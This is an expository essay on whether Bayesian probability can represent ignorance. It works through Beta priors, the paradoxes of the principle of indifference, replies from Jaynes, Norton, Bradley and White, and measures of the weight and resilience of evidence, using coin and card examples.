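# Bayesian posteriors and ignorance: priors, scarce data and weak evidence

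## How Bayesian inference works and what it is accused of

Bayesian inference is a method of reasoning from data by giving each hypothesis a probability and revising these probabilities as evidence comes in. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763. Statisticians use it in medicine, engineering and the sciences, and many philosophers regard it as the best available theory of rational belief. Its critics say that it cannot express ignorance, because every hypothesis gets a probability even when nobody knows anything about it. As a result, they argue, someone who knows nothing about a question can end up with an opinion that looks much like that of someone who knows a little.

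### Credence and chance

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. A chance is a feature of the world. For example, a bent coin may have a chance of 0.6 of landing heads whether or not anybody knows this. People who are unsure of a chance have credences about what it is.

Most Bayesians accept two norms for credences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states in simple form. One of them, Probabilism, applies to credences held at a single time. Given a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, it requires that the credences in them not be negative and that they sum to 1. It also requires additivity, which means that the credence in any broader proposition equals the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. For example,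 if the four possible results of two coin tosses (HH, HT, TH, TT) each get 0.25, then "the two tosses match" must get 0.5. The credences in a proposition and its negation therefore always sum to 1, so less confidence in one means more in the other.

The other norm, conditionalization, covers how probabilities should change with new evidence. A person who learns something sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with it to 0, then multiplies the rest by the same number so that they again sum to 1. This keeps the ratios between them unchanged. If the first toss lands heads, TH and TT go to 0, while HH and HT rise from 0.25 to 0.5 each.

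### Bayes's rule

Conditionalization leads directly to the formula that carries Bayes's name. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. P(E) is the average of the likelihoods over all the hypotheses, each weighted by its prior. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Dividing by P(E) makes the posteriors of all the hypotheses sum to 1.

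Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and a person gives each value a prior of 1/3. The coin lands heads once. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 1/12, 1/6 and 1/4. These add up to 1/2, and dividing each by that sum gives posteriors of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The person now leans slightly towards 0.75.

The probability of heads on the next toss is called the predictive probability. It is the average of the possible chances, weighted by the credences in them. It was 1/2 before the toss and is 7/12, or about 0.58, after it. The posterior is a distribution over the possible chances, which the predictive probability reduces to one number. Much of the disagreement over ignorance depends on whether people have the posterior or the predictive probability in mind.

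If a prior gives a value zero probability, no data can raise it, because 0 times any likelihood is still 0. *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayes Rules!*, describes a researcher who is sure that an unknown proportion lies below 0.25 and gives all higher values zero probability. After eight successes in ten trials, the posterior is concentrated just below 0.25, and a billion more observations would not move it above that limit.

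### A coin with any chance at all

Real coins do not come with a list of three candidate chances. Call the unknown chance of heads p and let it take any value between 0 and 1. A convenient family of priors for p is the Beta family. A Beta(a, b) distribution, with a and b both positive, has a density proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1),

and its mean is a/(a+b). With a = b = 1 both exponents are zero and the density is constant: this is the flat prior, which favours no value of p over any other. Bayes himself reached for this assumption in the case of an event about which one knows nothing.

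Now toss the coin n times and count h heads. For any given p, the likelihood of that count is proportional to p^h × (1−p)^(n−h). Multiplying by the prior just adds the exponents, so the product is proportional to

p^(a+h−1) × (1−p)^(b+n−h−1).

That is another Beta density, so updating only requires counting heads and tails. After h heads in n tosses, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a+h, b+n−h) posterior. Seven heads in ten tosses, for example, turn the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), into Beta(8, 4). The posterior is the same whatever the order of the tosses, and whether the update is done after each toss or once at the end.

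The predictive probability of heads on the next toss is the mean of the posterior, (a+h)/(a+b+n). With the flat prior this becomes (h+1)/(n+2), Laplace's "rule of succession" from the eighteenth century, and for seven heads in ten it gives 8/12, or about 0.67. A little algebra splits the general formula in two:

(a+h)/(a+b+n) = [(a+b)/(a+b+n)] × [a/(a+b)] + [n/(a+b+n)] × [h/n].

The right side of the equation contains the prior mean, a/(a+b), and the observed frequency of heads, h/n. The factors in front of them sum to 1, so the prediction is a weighted average of the frequency the person expected and the frequency observed. In the example, the prior mean of 0.5 has a weight of 2/12 and the observed frequency of 0.7 has a weight of 10/12.

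In the weights, a+b plays the same role as n, the number of tosses, so Cook (2026), in *Posterior mean*, calls it the prior's effective sample size. A person with a Beta(a, b) prior reasons as if they had already seen a+b tosses, a of them heads, though a and b need not be whole numbers. The flat prior counts as two tosses, one head and one tail. Cook shows that other standard models share the pattern. The weights are precisions (one divided by the variance) when the unknown quantity is the mean of a bell curve, and lengths of time when it is the rate at which events occur.

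Seamus Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, describes the same priors by two other numbers. The prior mean, a/(a+b), is the probability of heads a person starts with, and the sum a+b determines how far a given run of tosses will move it. Changing a or b alone changes both numbers. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both start at 0.5, but after seven heads in ten tosses, Beta(1, 1) gives 0.67 for heads on the next toss and Beta(50, 50) gives 57/110, or about 0.52.

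The textbook's main example uses films instead of tosses. Three friends want to know what share of recent films pass the Bechdel test, which requires at least two women who talk to each other about something other than a man. One friend expects most films to fail, another expects nearly all to pass, and the third cannot remember and has no idea. They look at 20 films, and 9 pass.

| Friend | Prior | Imaginary films | Prior mean | Posterior | Posterior mean |
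|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects failure | Beta(5, 11) | 16 | 0.31 | Beta(14, 22) | 0.39 |
| Has no idea | Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 0.50 | Beta(10, 12) | 0.45 |
| Expects success | Beta(14, 1) | 15 | 0.93 | Beta(23, 12) | 0.66 |

Bayes Rules! has a friend with no idea of the answer use a flat prior to represent that ignorance. This is ordinary textbook practice, and critics attack it.

More data shrink the differences that priors make. With the optimist's Beta(14, 1) prior, 6 passes among 13 films give a posterior mean of 0.71, and the prior still has slightly more than half the weight. With 46 passes among 99 films, nearly the same rate, the prior's weight falls to 13% and the posterior mean to 0.53. Bradley explains that as the number of tosses grows, the observed frequency settles on the true chance and the prior's weight goes to zero, so everyone with a prior of this kind converges on that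 chance. He adds that this rests on an assumption about the world, namely that the tosses come from a stable chance.

### Where the prior comes from

The two norms don't specify which prior to start with, and some priors that satisfy them are very odd. Bradley constructs one for two tosses of a coin, in which HT and TH each have a credence of 0.49, and HH and TT each have 0.01. (These figures are illustrative; Bradley's version is general.) The four credences sum to 1, and heads has a credence of 0.5 on either toss. But anyone who holds this prior and sees the first toss land heads must then be 98% confident that the second will land tails. The Beta priors avoid this because of their shape, which the rules of probability do not require.

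Philosophers call this the problem of the priors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how it divides Bayesians. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior, which gives little help to someone who knows nothing. Objective Bayesians also require priors to be free from bias, which they usually take to mean spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. This rule, called the principle of indifference, has long been controversial.

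### The charge

Critics made versions of the complaint about ignorance decades before machine learning researchers took it up. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, a 2025 position paper by Manchingal, the engineer Andrew Bradley and colleagues, brings nearly all of these versions together. Its senior author is Fabio Cuzzolin of Oxford Brookes University. The paper argues that learning systems need a better way to represent what they do not know. It starts from the common distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process, as with the toss of a coin whose chance is known, and no further information removes it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks as observations accumulate.

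Their example is a deck of cards. Giving the ace of spades a 1/52 probability of being drawn assumes that the deck is complete and standard. An unknown deck might have duplicates, missing cards or jokers, or consist of several packs shuffled together. They object that a Bayesian puts all this doubt into a single posterior distribution and does not state the lack of knowledge outright.

A made-up case illustrates the objection. One player has counted the deck and knows that it is standard. Another is certain that it holds 52 cards but thinks it equally likely to contain no ace of spades or two. The first player's probability for drawing that ace is 1/52. The second player's is the average of 0 and 2/52, which is also 1/52. The players have very different distributions over possible decks, yet they assign the same probability to drawing the ace. Manchingal's doctoral thesis, *Epistemic Deep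 Learning* (2025), repeats the argument almost word for word with a roulette wheel of unknown bias in place of the deck.

In their position paper, Manchingal and colleagues also object that Bayesian computation is slow in large models and that Bayes's rule treats new evidence as sharp and definite, which it often is not. They grant that hierarchical models, which put priors on the priors, might meet some of their objections but require a lot of computation. "We do not advocate for abandoning Bayesian approaches," they write. They want to generalize the Bayesian method with tools such as sets of probability distributions, or measures that can assign support to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them. Ordinary probability is a special case of most of these tools.

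What they say about ignorance itself comes down to five claims, each of which can be put in terms of the coin.

1. Belief must go somewhere even when knowledge is absent. A person who has never seen the coin still has to divide a total credence of 1 between heads and tails. Manchingal and colleagues trace a related trouble to additivity: evidence may support a group of hypotheses as a whole, yet a probability distribution has to parcel that support out among the individual members.

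2. The prior matters most when data are scarce. In the weighted average its share is (a+b)/(a+b+n). For the flat prior that is half after two tosses and 2% after 98. The critics add that no objective criterion settles the choice of prior, so the answer depends most on an arbitrary choice just where the evidence is thinnest.

3. Priors that statisticians call "uninformative" are not neutral. The paper singles out the Jeffreys prior, which a formula derives from the statistical model. According to Manchingal and colleagues, such priors change when one describes the same unknown quantity on a different scale (by the odds of heads, say, instead of the chance), and some are improper, meaning that their total mass is infinite and they are not probability distributions at all. The point about scales is a mathematical claim, and one can check it as such.

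4. Large-sample theory does not rescue small samples. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem lays down conditions under which, as data pile up, the posterior approaches a bell curve that no longer depends on the prior. The critics cite work on this theorem when they warn that an arbitrary prior can bias learning "for a long time". A promise about endless tosses may be worth little to someone who has ten.

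5. No knowledge and weak evidence look alike. In the paper's words, "Bayesian posteriors may appear similar whether we have no knowledge or weak evidence", and the authors think that this can breed false confidence. Someone with the flat prior who has seen no tosses gives heads 0.5. After one head and one tail the posterior is Beta(2, 2), and the answer for the next toss is 0.5 again.

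## Complete ignorance and the additivity of probability

One complaint about probability is that we must assign belief somewhere even when we know nothing. A stricter version is an argument from four premises that no probability distribution can be neutral about everything.

1. A person can be completely ignorant about a set of possibilities, which means having no evidence that bears on which of them is true.
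2. A person who has no reason to favour any of several possibilities should believe them all to the same degree.
3. Describing the same possibilities in other words provides no evidence about them, so complete ignorance survives a change of description.
4. Degrees of belief are probabilities, and therefore additive.

Together these lead to contradictions, though each sounds harmless on its own. Bayesians want to keep the fourth, so they have to reject or restrict one of the others.

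### The principle of indifference

The second premise is the principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes named in 1921, though the idea is much older. It has had some striking successes, and *Indifference*, a chapter of van Fraassen's 1989 book on symmetry in science, describes one of them. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon wanted to know how often a needle will land across a line when it falls on a floor of parallel lines two needle lengths apart. If all angles and all distances from the nearest line are equally probable, the answer is 1/π, or about 0.32. The results of later experiments agree very well with Buffon's figure.

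Keynes also saw where the principle of indifference goes wrong. Suppose a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and nobody has any idea which. The principle gives each country a probability of 1/3. But Ireland and Great Britain together make up the British Isles, so one can equally well say that the man comes from either France or the British Isles. The principle then gives France a probability of 1/2, although nobody has learned anything more about the man.

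The same problem arises with the coin. Suppose someone knows nothing about it and is about to toss it twice. If they treat the four possible sequences as equally likely, the probability of two heads is 1/4. If they instead treat the possible numbers of heads (none, one or two) as equally likely, the probability is 1/3, which also follows from a flat prior on the coin's chance of heads.

Preferring the longer list because it is more detailed does not help, and neither does a similar rule from Keynes, which bars using the principle on both of two lists when one comes from the other by merging or splitting. *Why Not Bayes*, a chapter by the philosopher of science John Norton, gives two reasons why. A quantity that varies continuously has no most detailed list, since we can always cut its range into smaller intervals. And even when there is a most detailed list, a sufficiently ignorant person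 may not know which one it is.

### Boxes, wine and water

Van Fraassen's example is a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If all edge lengths are equally probable, the probability that a cube has an edge shorter than 1 cm is 1/2. But the faces of these cubes have areas of up to 4 square cm, and an edge is shorter than 1 cm exactly when the face is smaller than 1 square cm. If all areas are equally probable, the probability is therefore 1/4. If all volumes, which go up to 8 cubic cm, are equally probable, it is 1/8.

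Bradley uses the factory to separate two kinds of symmetry. "The edge is under 1 cm" and "the face is under 1 square cm" must describe the same cubes, so there is a positive reason to give them the same credence. Bradley calls this an explicit invariance. People treat short and long edges alike only because they have no reason not to, which Bradley calls a default invariance. A Bayesian could respect the explicit invariances and ignore the default ones, but many priors would then remain, and indifference would give no way to choose among them.

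Many writers have said instead that such problems are ill-posed because they do not specify which quantity is uniformly distributed. Van Fraassen objects that this abandons the principle while seeming to defend it. The principle was meant to supply a distribution when that information is missing, so it would not be needed if the problem already specified which quantity was uniformly distributed.

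Even if length is more basic than area, neither quantity is more basic in a problem about wine and water that goes back to Richard von Mises. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton 2008) describes a glass of wine mixed with water, in which the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water is then also between 1/2 and 2. If all water-to-wine ratios are equally probable, the probability that the glass holds more water than wine is 2/3, because the interval from 1 to 2 is two thirds of the range. If all wine-to-water ratios are equally probable, it is 1/3. Swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns one description into the other, so any reason to prefer one is an equally good reason to prefer the other.

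Norton goes further and works out which priors the symmetry allows. Let x be the ratio of water to wine and p its probability density. If the ratio of wine to water, 1/x, is to have the same density, then p must satisfy

p(1/x) × (1/x) = p(x) × x

for every x in the range. A constant density fails this test. The density 1/(x ln 4) passes it, as do infinitely many others, and all of them give "more water than wine" a probability of 1/2. So the difficulty is not which of the two ratios should have the uniform prior. The symmetry rules out a uniform prior on either.

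A density proportional to 1/x spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of x, and van Fraassen considers whether it could save the principle of indifference in general. When a quantity is always positive and the unit of measurement should not matter, this is the only distribution that stays the same when the unit changes. It also resolves the cube factory problem if the range excludes zero. For edges between 1 and 3 cm, the probability of an edge of at most 2 cm is log 2/log 3, or 0.63. For faces between 1 and 9 square cm, the probability of a face of at most 4 square cm is also 0.63.

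The philosopher Peter Milne found that the logarithmic repair fails for wine and water. If a 10 cc mixture contains at least 1 cc of each liquid, the share of water in the total lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and the logarithmic rule gives a probability of 0.27 that water makes up at least half. Applied instead to the ratio of wine to water, which lies between 1/9 and 9, the rule gives the same event a probability of 0.5. The rule gives consistent probabilities when a quantity is multiplied by a constant or raised to a power, but converting a ratio to a share also requires addition.

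### A single value for ignorance

Most philosophers conclude from these paradoxes that the principle of indifference is faulty. Norton considers the principle almost a platitude, since it only requires that differences in belief have reasons. He blames the paradoxes on the assumption that beliefs must be probabilities, so he drops it and works out what state of belief follows from the other premises.

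When exactly one of at least three possibilities is true and a person is completely ignorant of which, indifference gives each possibility the same degree of belief, which Norton calls I. It is neither certainty nor complete disbelief, and it need not be a number. Merging the last two possibilities leaves the person as ignorant as before, so everything on the resulting shorter list also gets a single value. That value must be I because the first possibility is on both lists, so the merged item gets I too. Repeating the step with other mergers gives I to every combination of possibilities short of the whole list. "France", "Ireland" and "Ireland or Great Britain" therefore all get the same value.

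Additivity causes a contradiction here. The probability of "Ireland or Great Britain" must be the sum of the probabilities of its parts, so I = I + I, which is true only if I is 0. But then the three countries have a total probability of 0 instead of 1. Zero would also express ignorance poorly, because conditionalization can never raise it.

The weak point in this derivation is the merging, because someone might think that the difference between a list of two and a list of three matters. So Norton gives another derivation that relies on negation. Someone is about to receive a coded message and has two code books that give every code opposite meanings. Code 6, for instance, means "sea" in one book and "not sea" in the other. The person first assumes that one book is in use and considers how credible each message would be, then learns that the other book is in use. If the person really knows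 nothing about the matter, this should change nothing, so "sea" and "not sea" deserve the same degree of belief. This derivation doesn't count items, and its symmetry is exact because negating a proposition twice returns the original.

The negation rule gives each proposition the same value as its negation, but it doesn't relate one such pair to another. Norton therefore adds monotonicity, the rule that a proposition never gets less belief than one that entails it. In Keynes's example, "France" entails "France or Ireland". That is the negation of "Great Britain", so it has the same value as "Great Britain", and France therefore gets no more belief than Great Britain. By the same reasoning, Great Britain gets no more than France, so the two are equal. Repeating the argument for Ireland gives a single value for every proposition that could be either true or false.

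With only two possibilities, such as heads and tails in one coin toss, negation and additivity are compatible. Negation requires the two probabilities to be equal and additivity requires them to sum to 1, so each is 1/2. This may be why 0.5 looks like a natural expression of ignorance. With three possibilities, negation would require a probability of 1/2 for each, and the total would be 1.5 instead of 1.

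### Symmetries that leave no room for a prior

Bayesians could respond to the wine-water case by giving up on uniform priors and requiring only that the prior be the same under symmetric descriptions, as the density 1/(x ln 4) is. Norton shows that complete ignorance rules this out as well.

Suppose that all anyone knows about a quantity x is that it lies between 0 and 1. One can describe it just as well by y = 1 − x, which also lies between 0 and 1. This transformation is self-inverting, meaning that the same formula leads back from y to x, so neither description has any feature that the other lacks. The prior for y should then be the same function as the prior for x. Many priors satisfy this, including the flat one. But there are other self-inverting transformations of the same range, and one of them is

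y = 1 − √(2x − x²),

whose graph is a quarter of a circle. The prior should be the same under this description too.

No prior can satisfy both requirements. In both formulas, y falls as x rises. The first takes 0.2 to 0.8, so the probability that x is below 0.2 equals the probability that y is above 0.8. Since x and y have the same prior, it also equals the probability that x is above 0.8. The quarter-circle formula takes 0.2 to 0.4, so by the same reasoning the probability that x is below 0.2 equals the probability that x is above 0.4. Therefore x is as likely to be above 0.4 as above 0.8, and the values in between have zero probability. Starting from 0.4 instead of 0.2 rules out everything between 0.2 and 0.6. Every point between 0 and 1 lies in the gap produced by some starting value, so the density must be zero everywhere and cannot add up to 1.

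A completely ignorant person has no reason to prefer the ordinary scale to the quarter-circle formula, even though few people would ever describe a quantity by that formula. Someone who knows that x is a length or a chance may have good reason to prefer the ordinary scale, but that reason depends on knowing something about x.

### Coherence, learning and invariance

Bradley describes the conflict in terms of three things people want from credences. Coherence means that the credences do not commit a person to bets that together are certain to lose money. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that someone who must take one side of every bet can avoid such losses only by obeying the rules of probability. Learning means that relevant evidence improves the credences. Invariance means that irrelevant differences in how a situation is presented do not affect the credences.

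Bradley's first impossibility result is that no coherent credence function is invariant under every transformation of the possibilities. A transformation can replace different possibilities with the same one. For a single coin toss, it can replace both heads and tails with heads. This turns the proposition "heads or tails", which has credence 1, into "heads", so invariance requires heads to have credence 1 too. Replacing both with tails likewise requires tails to have credence 1. But additivity requires the credences of heads and tails to sum to 1.

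Bradley concedes that this demand is implausibly strong. Even some weaker demands, which probabilities can meet, are undesirable. If credences must stay the same however one shuffles the possible sequences of tosses, every sequence of a given length gets the same probability. The credence in heads on the next toss then stays at 0.5 even after a hundred heads in a row, so one can learn nothing about the coin by tossing it. Other symmetries produce the opposite fault. If the order of the tosses must not matter, and credences must also respect every transformation that preserves the structure of the problem, the prior's effective sample size shrinks to zero. Someone with this prior is certain from the start that the coin will always land the same way, and after one toss is certain which way that is.

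Another of Bradley's results uses a more modest demand, that credences should not depend on what the categories are called or on whether someone has pooled several of them into one. No single probability function can satisfy this. In Keynes's example, if swapping the names of three countries must leave credences unchanged, each country gets 1/3. If two of them are pooled, the same requirement gives 1/2 to the pair and 1/2 to the third country. So the impossibility arises even without demanding absurdly many symmetries.

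Bradley distinguishes complete ignorance from what he calls structured ignorance. Suppose someone hears only that there are four propositions, A, B, C and D. Nobody can say how confident this person should be in B after learning A, because the person knows of no connection between the propositions. Now suppose the person is told that A and B are heads on the first and second toss of a coin whose bias is unknown, and C and D are tails on the same tosses. This person knows that A and C exclude each other and that the order of the tosses is irrelevant, and can learn about the coin from its results. The flat prior on a coin's chance of heads describes someone in this second situation, who does not know the chance but knows a good deal about how coins work.

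### What each reply gives up

The physicist Edwin Jaynes made the most ambitious attempt to save the principle of indifference. *The Well-Posed Problem* (Jaynes 1973) takes its main example from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Someone tosses a long straw at random onto a circle, and we want the probability that the part inside the circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/2 if all distances between the straw and the centre are equally likely, 1/3 if all the angles at which the straw meets the circle are equally likely, and 1/4 if the midpoint of the part inside is equally likely to fall anywhere in the circle.

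Jaynes applies indifference to problems instead of events. The question does not mention the exact size or position of the circle. If it has a definite answer, the answer must be the same for a slightly smaller circle or one slightly to the left. Jaynes derives the distribution from transformation groups, his term for sets of changes that leave a problem the same. To be unaffected by changes of size, the distribution must give the chord's midpoint probability s^q of lying within a fraction s of the radius from the centre, for some positive number q. This excludes the answer 1/3. To be unaffected by changes of position as well, the distribution must have q = 1. The straw makes a long enough chord exactly when the midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and 128 hits fitted the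 predicted distribution closely.

This is a real achievement, but it does not come from complete ignorance. Jaynes expects the prediction to hold only when the thrower's aim is poor compared with the size of the circle, which is a fact about the thrower. Van Fraassen argues more generally that such symmetries are assumptions about the physical situation that may or may not hold. Jaynes also admits that the method does not solve the wine-water problem, which leaves so much open that "the invariance group is too large" and no distribution can satisfy it.

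In a textbook published in 2003, Jaynes rejected the premise that complete ignorance defines a problem. The phrase, he wrote, is "too vague to define any mathematically well-posed problem" until someone specifies which changes leave the problem the same. Norton calls this circular, because the only evidence of vagueness is that Jaynes's method gives no answer. He also doubts some of the symmetries that Jaynes does accept. To derive a Jeffreys prior for a length of time, Jaynes imagines two observers who use different units but are in the same state of knowledge. But if one uses minutes and the other seconds, both know that the number of seconds will be sixty times the number of minutes. Whether or not the charge of circularity is fair, Jaynes's reply gives priors only to people who know which symmetries their problem has. In *Ignorance priors and transformation groups*, the textbook's chapter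 on the subject, Jaynes describes the task of turning prior information into a unique prior as the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

Jon Williamson, a philosopher who defends objective Bayesianism, rejects the premise that all descriptions are equally good. On this view, as Bradley reports it, a person's evidence determines which quantity is basic. The person spreads credence evenly over that quantity and calculates the probabilities of the others from it. Anyone who hears that the factory makes cubes of random edge length should answer 1/2, and anyone who hears about random face areas should answer 1/4. This makes sense if the wording carries information about the machinery, for example that a machine sets the edge length. But then the person was not completely ignorant. If the wording carries no such information, credences depend on how the problem happens to be phrased.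 And the two descriptions of the wine and water give no evidence for treating either ratio as basic.

Roger White defends indifference differently, by restricting when it applies. *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* separates a weak principle, which White and Keynes support, from a strong one that Richard Pettigrew supports. The weak principle requires equal credence in two propositions when the evidence bears on them symmetrically. The strong one adds that when there is no evidence, every possibility is symmetric with every other. White argues that the paradoxes produce an absurdity without any assumption about credence. Suppose the evidence is symmetric between Ireland and France, and also between France and "Ireland or Great Britain". Then it must be symmetric between Ireland and "Ireland or Great Britain". But "Ireland or Great Britain" is true whenever "Ireland" is, and in other cases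 besides, so the evidence favours it. One of the original judgements of symmetry must therefore have been false, and the weak principle is not the source of the absurdity.

White thus denies that ignorance remains symmetric when possibilities merge. As a result, the weak principle no longer provides a prior, because it does not determine which judgement of symmetry was false. Meacham (2014), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, argues that White's defence fails. Norton accepts the conclusion that White finds absurd, since "Ireland" and "Ireland or Great Britain" have the same value in Norton's ignorance state. White's view is stronger on this point. Offered the same prize on either proposition, anyone would choose "Ireland or Great Britain", and giving both the same value provides no reason for that choice. According to Norton, Eva (2019), in *Principles of Indifference*, instead allows some degrees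 of support to be incomparable.

The simplest reply is that nobody is ever completely ignorant. Bradley thinks people almost never are, and that they can at least make some provisional assumptions about the structure of a problem. Norton answers in *Why Not Bayes* that one can always imagine knowing less, until the symmetries return. He adds that the same neutrality can come from facts instead of ignorance, because the laws of some physical systems leave several outcomes open without giving any of them a probability. Bradley's reply is strong for ordinary statistics, since people who study coins or patients know a lot about them. But it does not remove the paradoxes. A visitor to the cube factory knows geometry and the range of sizes, and may know a good deal about iron, but still has no reason to spread credence evenly over lengths instead of areas. Anyone who relies on this reply also has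 to stop calling a flat prior neutral and defend it by what is known about the case.

The last option is to give up additivity, as Norton does. He admits that his single value for ignorance can be neither added nor updated by Bayesian methods, so someone in complete ignorance cannot learn from a run of tosses. Bradley prefers to weaken coherence and replace the single probability function with a set of them.

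## No evidence, weak evidence and evidence of an even chance

Suppose the flat prior fairly describes the beliefs of someone who understands coins but has never seen this one tossed. That person gives heads a probability of 0.5, and so does someone who has seen 500 heads in a thousand tosses. But their posteriors differ greatly, and even a posterior leaves out some things about the evidence that critics care about.

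### Balance, weight and specificity

The balance of evidence is how far it favours a proposition over its negation. The weight of evidence is how much relevant evidence there is, whichever way it points. Zero tosses and a hundred tosses with fifty heads are equally balanced between heads and tails, but only the hundred tosses have any weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) adds that evidence can also be balanced because it conflicts, as when two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased.

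Specificity is how narrowly the evidence picks out an answer. Evidence that a coin's chance of heads is 5/6 is more specific than evidence that the chance lies between 2/3 and 1. Someone who spreads credence evenly over that range will still predict heads with a probability of 5/6, so the predictive probability can hide a lack of specificity as well as a lack of weight. The philosopher James Joyce discussed all three features in a 2005 paper and argued that a single probability function represents them badly.

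The idea of weight goes back to at least 1878, when the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that a state of belief needs two numbers, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it. Keynes observed in 1921 that new evidence "increases the weight of an argument" whether it raises or lowers the probability. Peden (2018) keeps Keynes's phrase "weight of argument" because "weight of evidence" has other uses. Some writers use it for how strongly the evidence confirms a hypothesis, and lawyers usually use it for the balance of evidence. The economist David Schmeidler gave the modern form of the complaint in 1989, in a passage quoted in Hosni's *Towards a Bayesian Theory of Second-Order Uncertainty* (2012). He objected that when the information about an event and its negation is symmetric, each gets a probability of 1/2, whether that information is "meager or abundant".

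Karl Popper turned the point into a paradox. Someone who knows nothing about a coin gives heads a probability of 0.5. They then receive ideal evidence, a report of a very long run of tosses in which almost exactly half landed heads, and still give heads a probability of 0.5. On the usual Bayesian definition, evidence is irrelevant to a proposition if it leaves its probability unchanged. The best evidence anyone could have about the coin therefore seems irrelevant to how it will land.

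### Three coins

Three coins each start with a flat prior. Nobody has tossed the first, the second has landed heads once and tails once, and the third has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses.

| Coin | Distribution for the chance of heads | Probability of heads | Standard deviation | Probability of heads after one more head | Credence that the chance is between 0.45 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
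| Never tossed | Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.667 | 0.10 |
| 1 head in 2 | Beta(2, 2) | 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.600 | 0.15 |
| 500 heads in 1,000 | Beta(501, 501) | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.5005 | over 0.99 |

The standard deviation measures how widely a distribution spreads around its mean. It is eighteen times larger for the untossed coin than for the coin with a thousand tosses, so anyone who looks at the whole distribution can easily tell the two coins apart.

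There is an exact link between this spread and how far one more head moves the prediction. Let the distribution for the chance p have mean m and variance v, the variance being the square of the standard deviation. The probability of heads on two tosses in a row is the average of p², which equals m² + v. Dividing by m, the probability that the first toss lands heads, gives the probability of a second head after a first:

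m + v/m.

One head therefore raises the prediction by v/m. For the untossed coin this is (1/12)/(1/2), or 1/6, which takes 0.5 to 0.667.

The difference in weight therefore already shows in credences about ordinary events. The probability that the next two tosses both land heads is 0.333 for the untossed coin, 0.300 for the coin with two tosses and 0.250 for the coin with a thousand. This helps Bayesians such as de Finetti, who did not believe in objective chances and would not want to rely on credences about them. It also answers Popper, because his ideal evidence is highly relevant to whether the next two tosses both land heads, even though it is irrelevant to whether the next one does.

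The standard deviations of Beta(1, 1) and Beta(2, 2) are fairly close, so the complaint that no knowledge and weak evidence look alike is true of these two distributions. This is hardly a fault, because two tosses are very little evidence, and a method that made them look very different from none would overstate that evidence.

Bayesian decision theory also uses weight. Suppose someone will win $100 for calling a coin's next toss correctly and can pay to watch one toss first. Without watching, the call has probability 0.5 of being right for any of the three coins. For the coin that has never been tossed, watching one toss raises that probability to 0.667, so it is worth up to $16.67. It is worth up to $10 for the coin with two tosses and about 5 cents for the coin with a thousand.

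### Resilience and the A_p distribution

The philosopher Brian Skyrms called the stability that the thousand tosses provide "resilience". His 1977 definition starts with a chosen set of propositions that one might learn. Resilience is 1 minus the largest shift that learning any combination of them could cause in the probability. If the set contains the results of the next ten tosses, the largest shift comes from ten heads or ten tails. Ten heads would move the untossed coin's probability of heads from 0.5 to 11/12, so its resilience is 0.58. Resilience is 0.64 for the coin with two tosses and 0.995 for the coin with a thousand.

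How resilient a credence is depends on which possible new evidence we consider. After a long record of tosses, another ten would barely change the credence, but learning that someone swapped the coin last night could change it a lot.

A narrow distribution is also not always a sign of more evidence. Someone who expects mostly tails and starts from Beta(1, 9) has a standard deviation of 0.090. If the coin then lands heads, the posterior is Beta(2, 9) and the standard deviation rises to 0.111, because the unexpected result makes the person less certain about the chance of heads. The weight of the evidence has still increased, as Keynes said it must. In the Beta family, the effective sample size a+b reflects this increase, rising from 10 to 11, but many priors have no such number.

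Jaynes extended the idea to propositions that have no chance. Someone might give a probability of 0.5 both to heads on an ordinary penny and to the existence of life on Mars. A few more tosses would hardly change the opinion about the penny, whereas one good fossil would change the opinion about Mars completely. To express this, Jaynes introduced a family of propositions written A_p, which *Ap distribution* (2024), an online explanation of the idea, describes as probabilities about a probability. If A is the proposition of interest and E is any other evidence, A_p satisfies

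P(A | A_p, E) = p.

Given A_p, the probability of A is p, no matter what else one learns. The ordinary probability of A is the average of p, weighted by one's credence in each A_p. These credences cluster around p = 0.5 for the penny but spread widely for life on Mars.

For a coin, A_p plays the same role as "the chance of heads is p", so the mathematics is the same as for the three coins. Jaynes adds a way to express weight for questions that don't involve repeatable trials, but it is hard to say what A_p means in such cases. A penny's shape and the way people toss it could make A_p true. It is much less clear what fact about Mars could fix the probability of life there at 0.3 regardless of any further evidence.

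Other cases have even less structure. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. There is no obvious model of what comes next, so anyone following the advice to look at the whole distribution must first decide which distribution to use.

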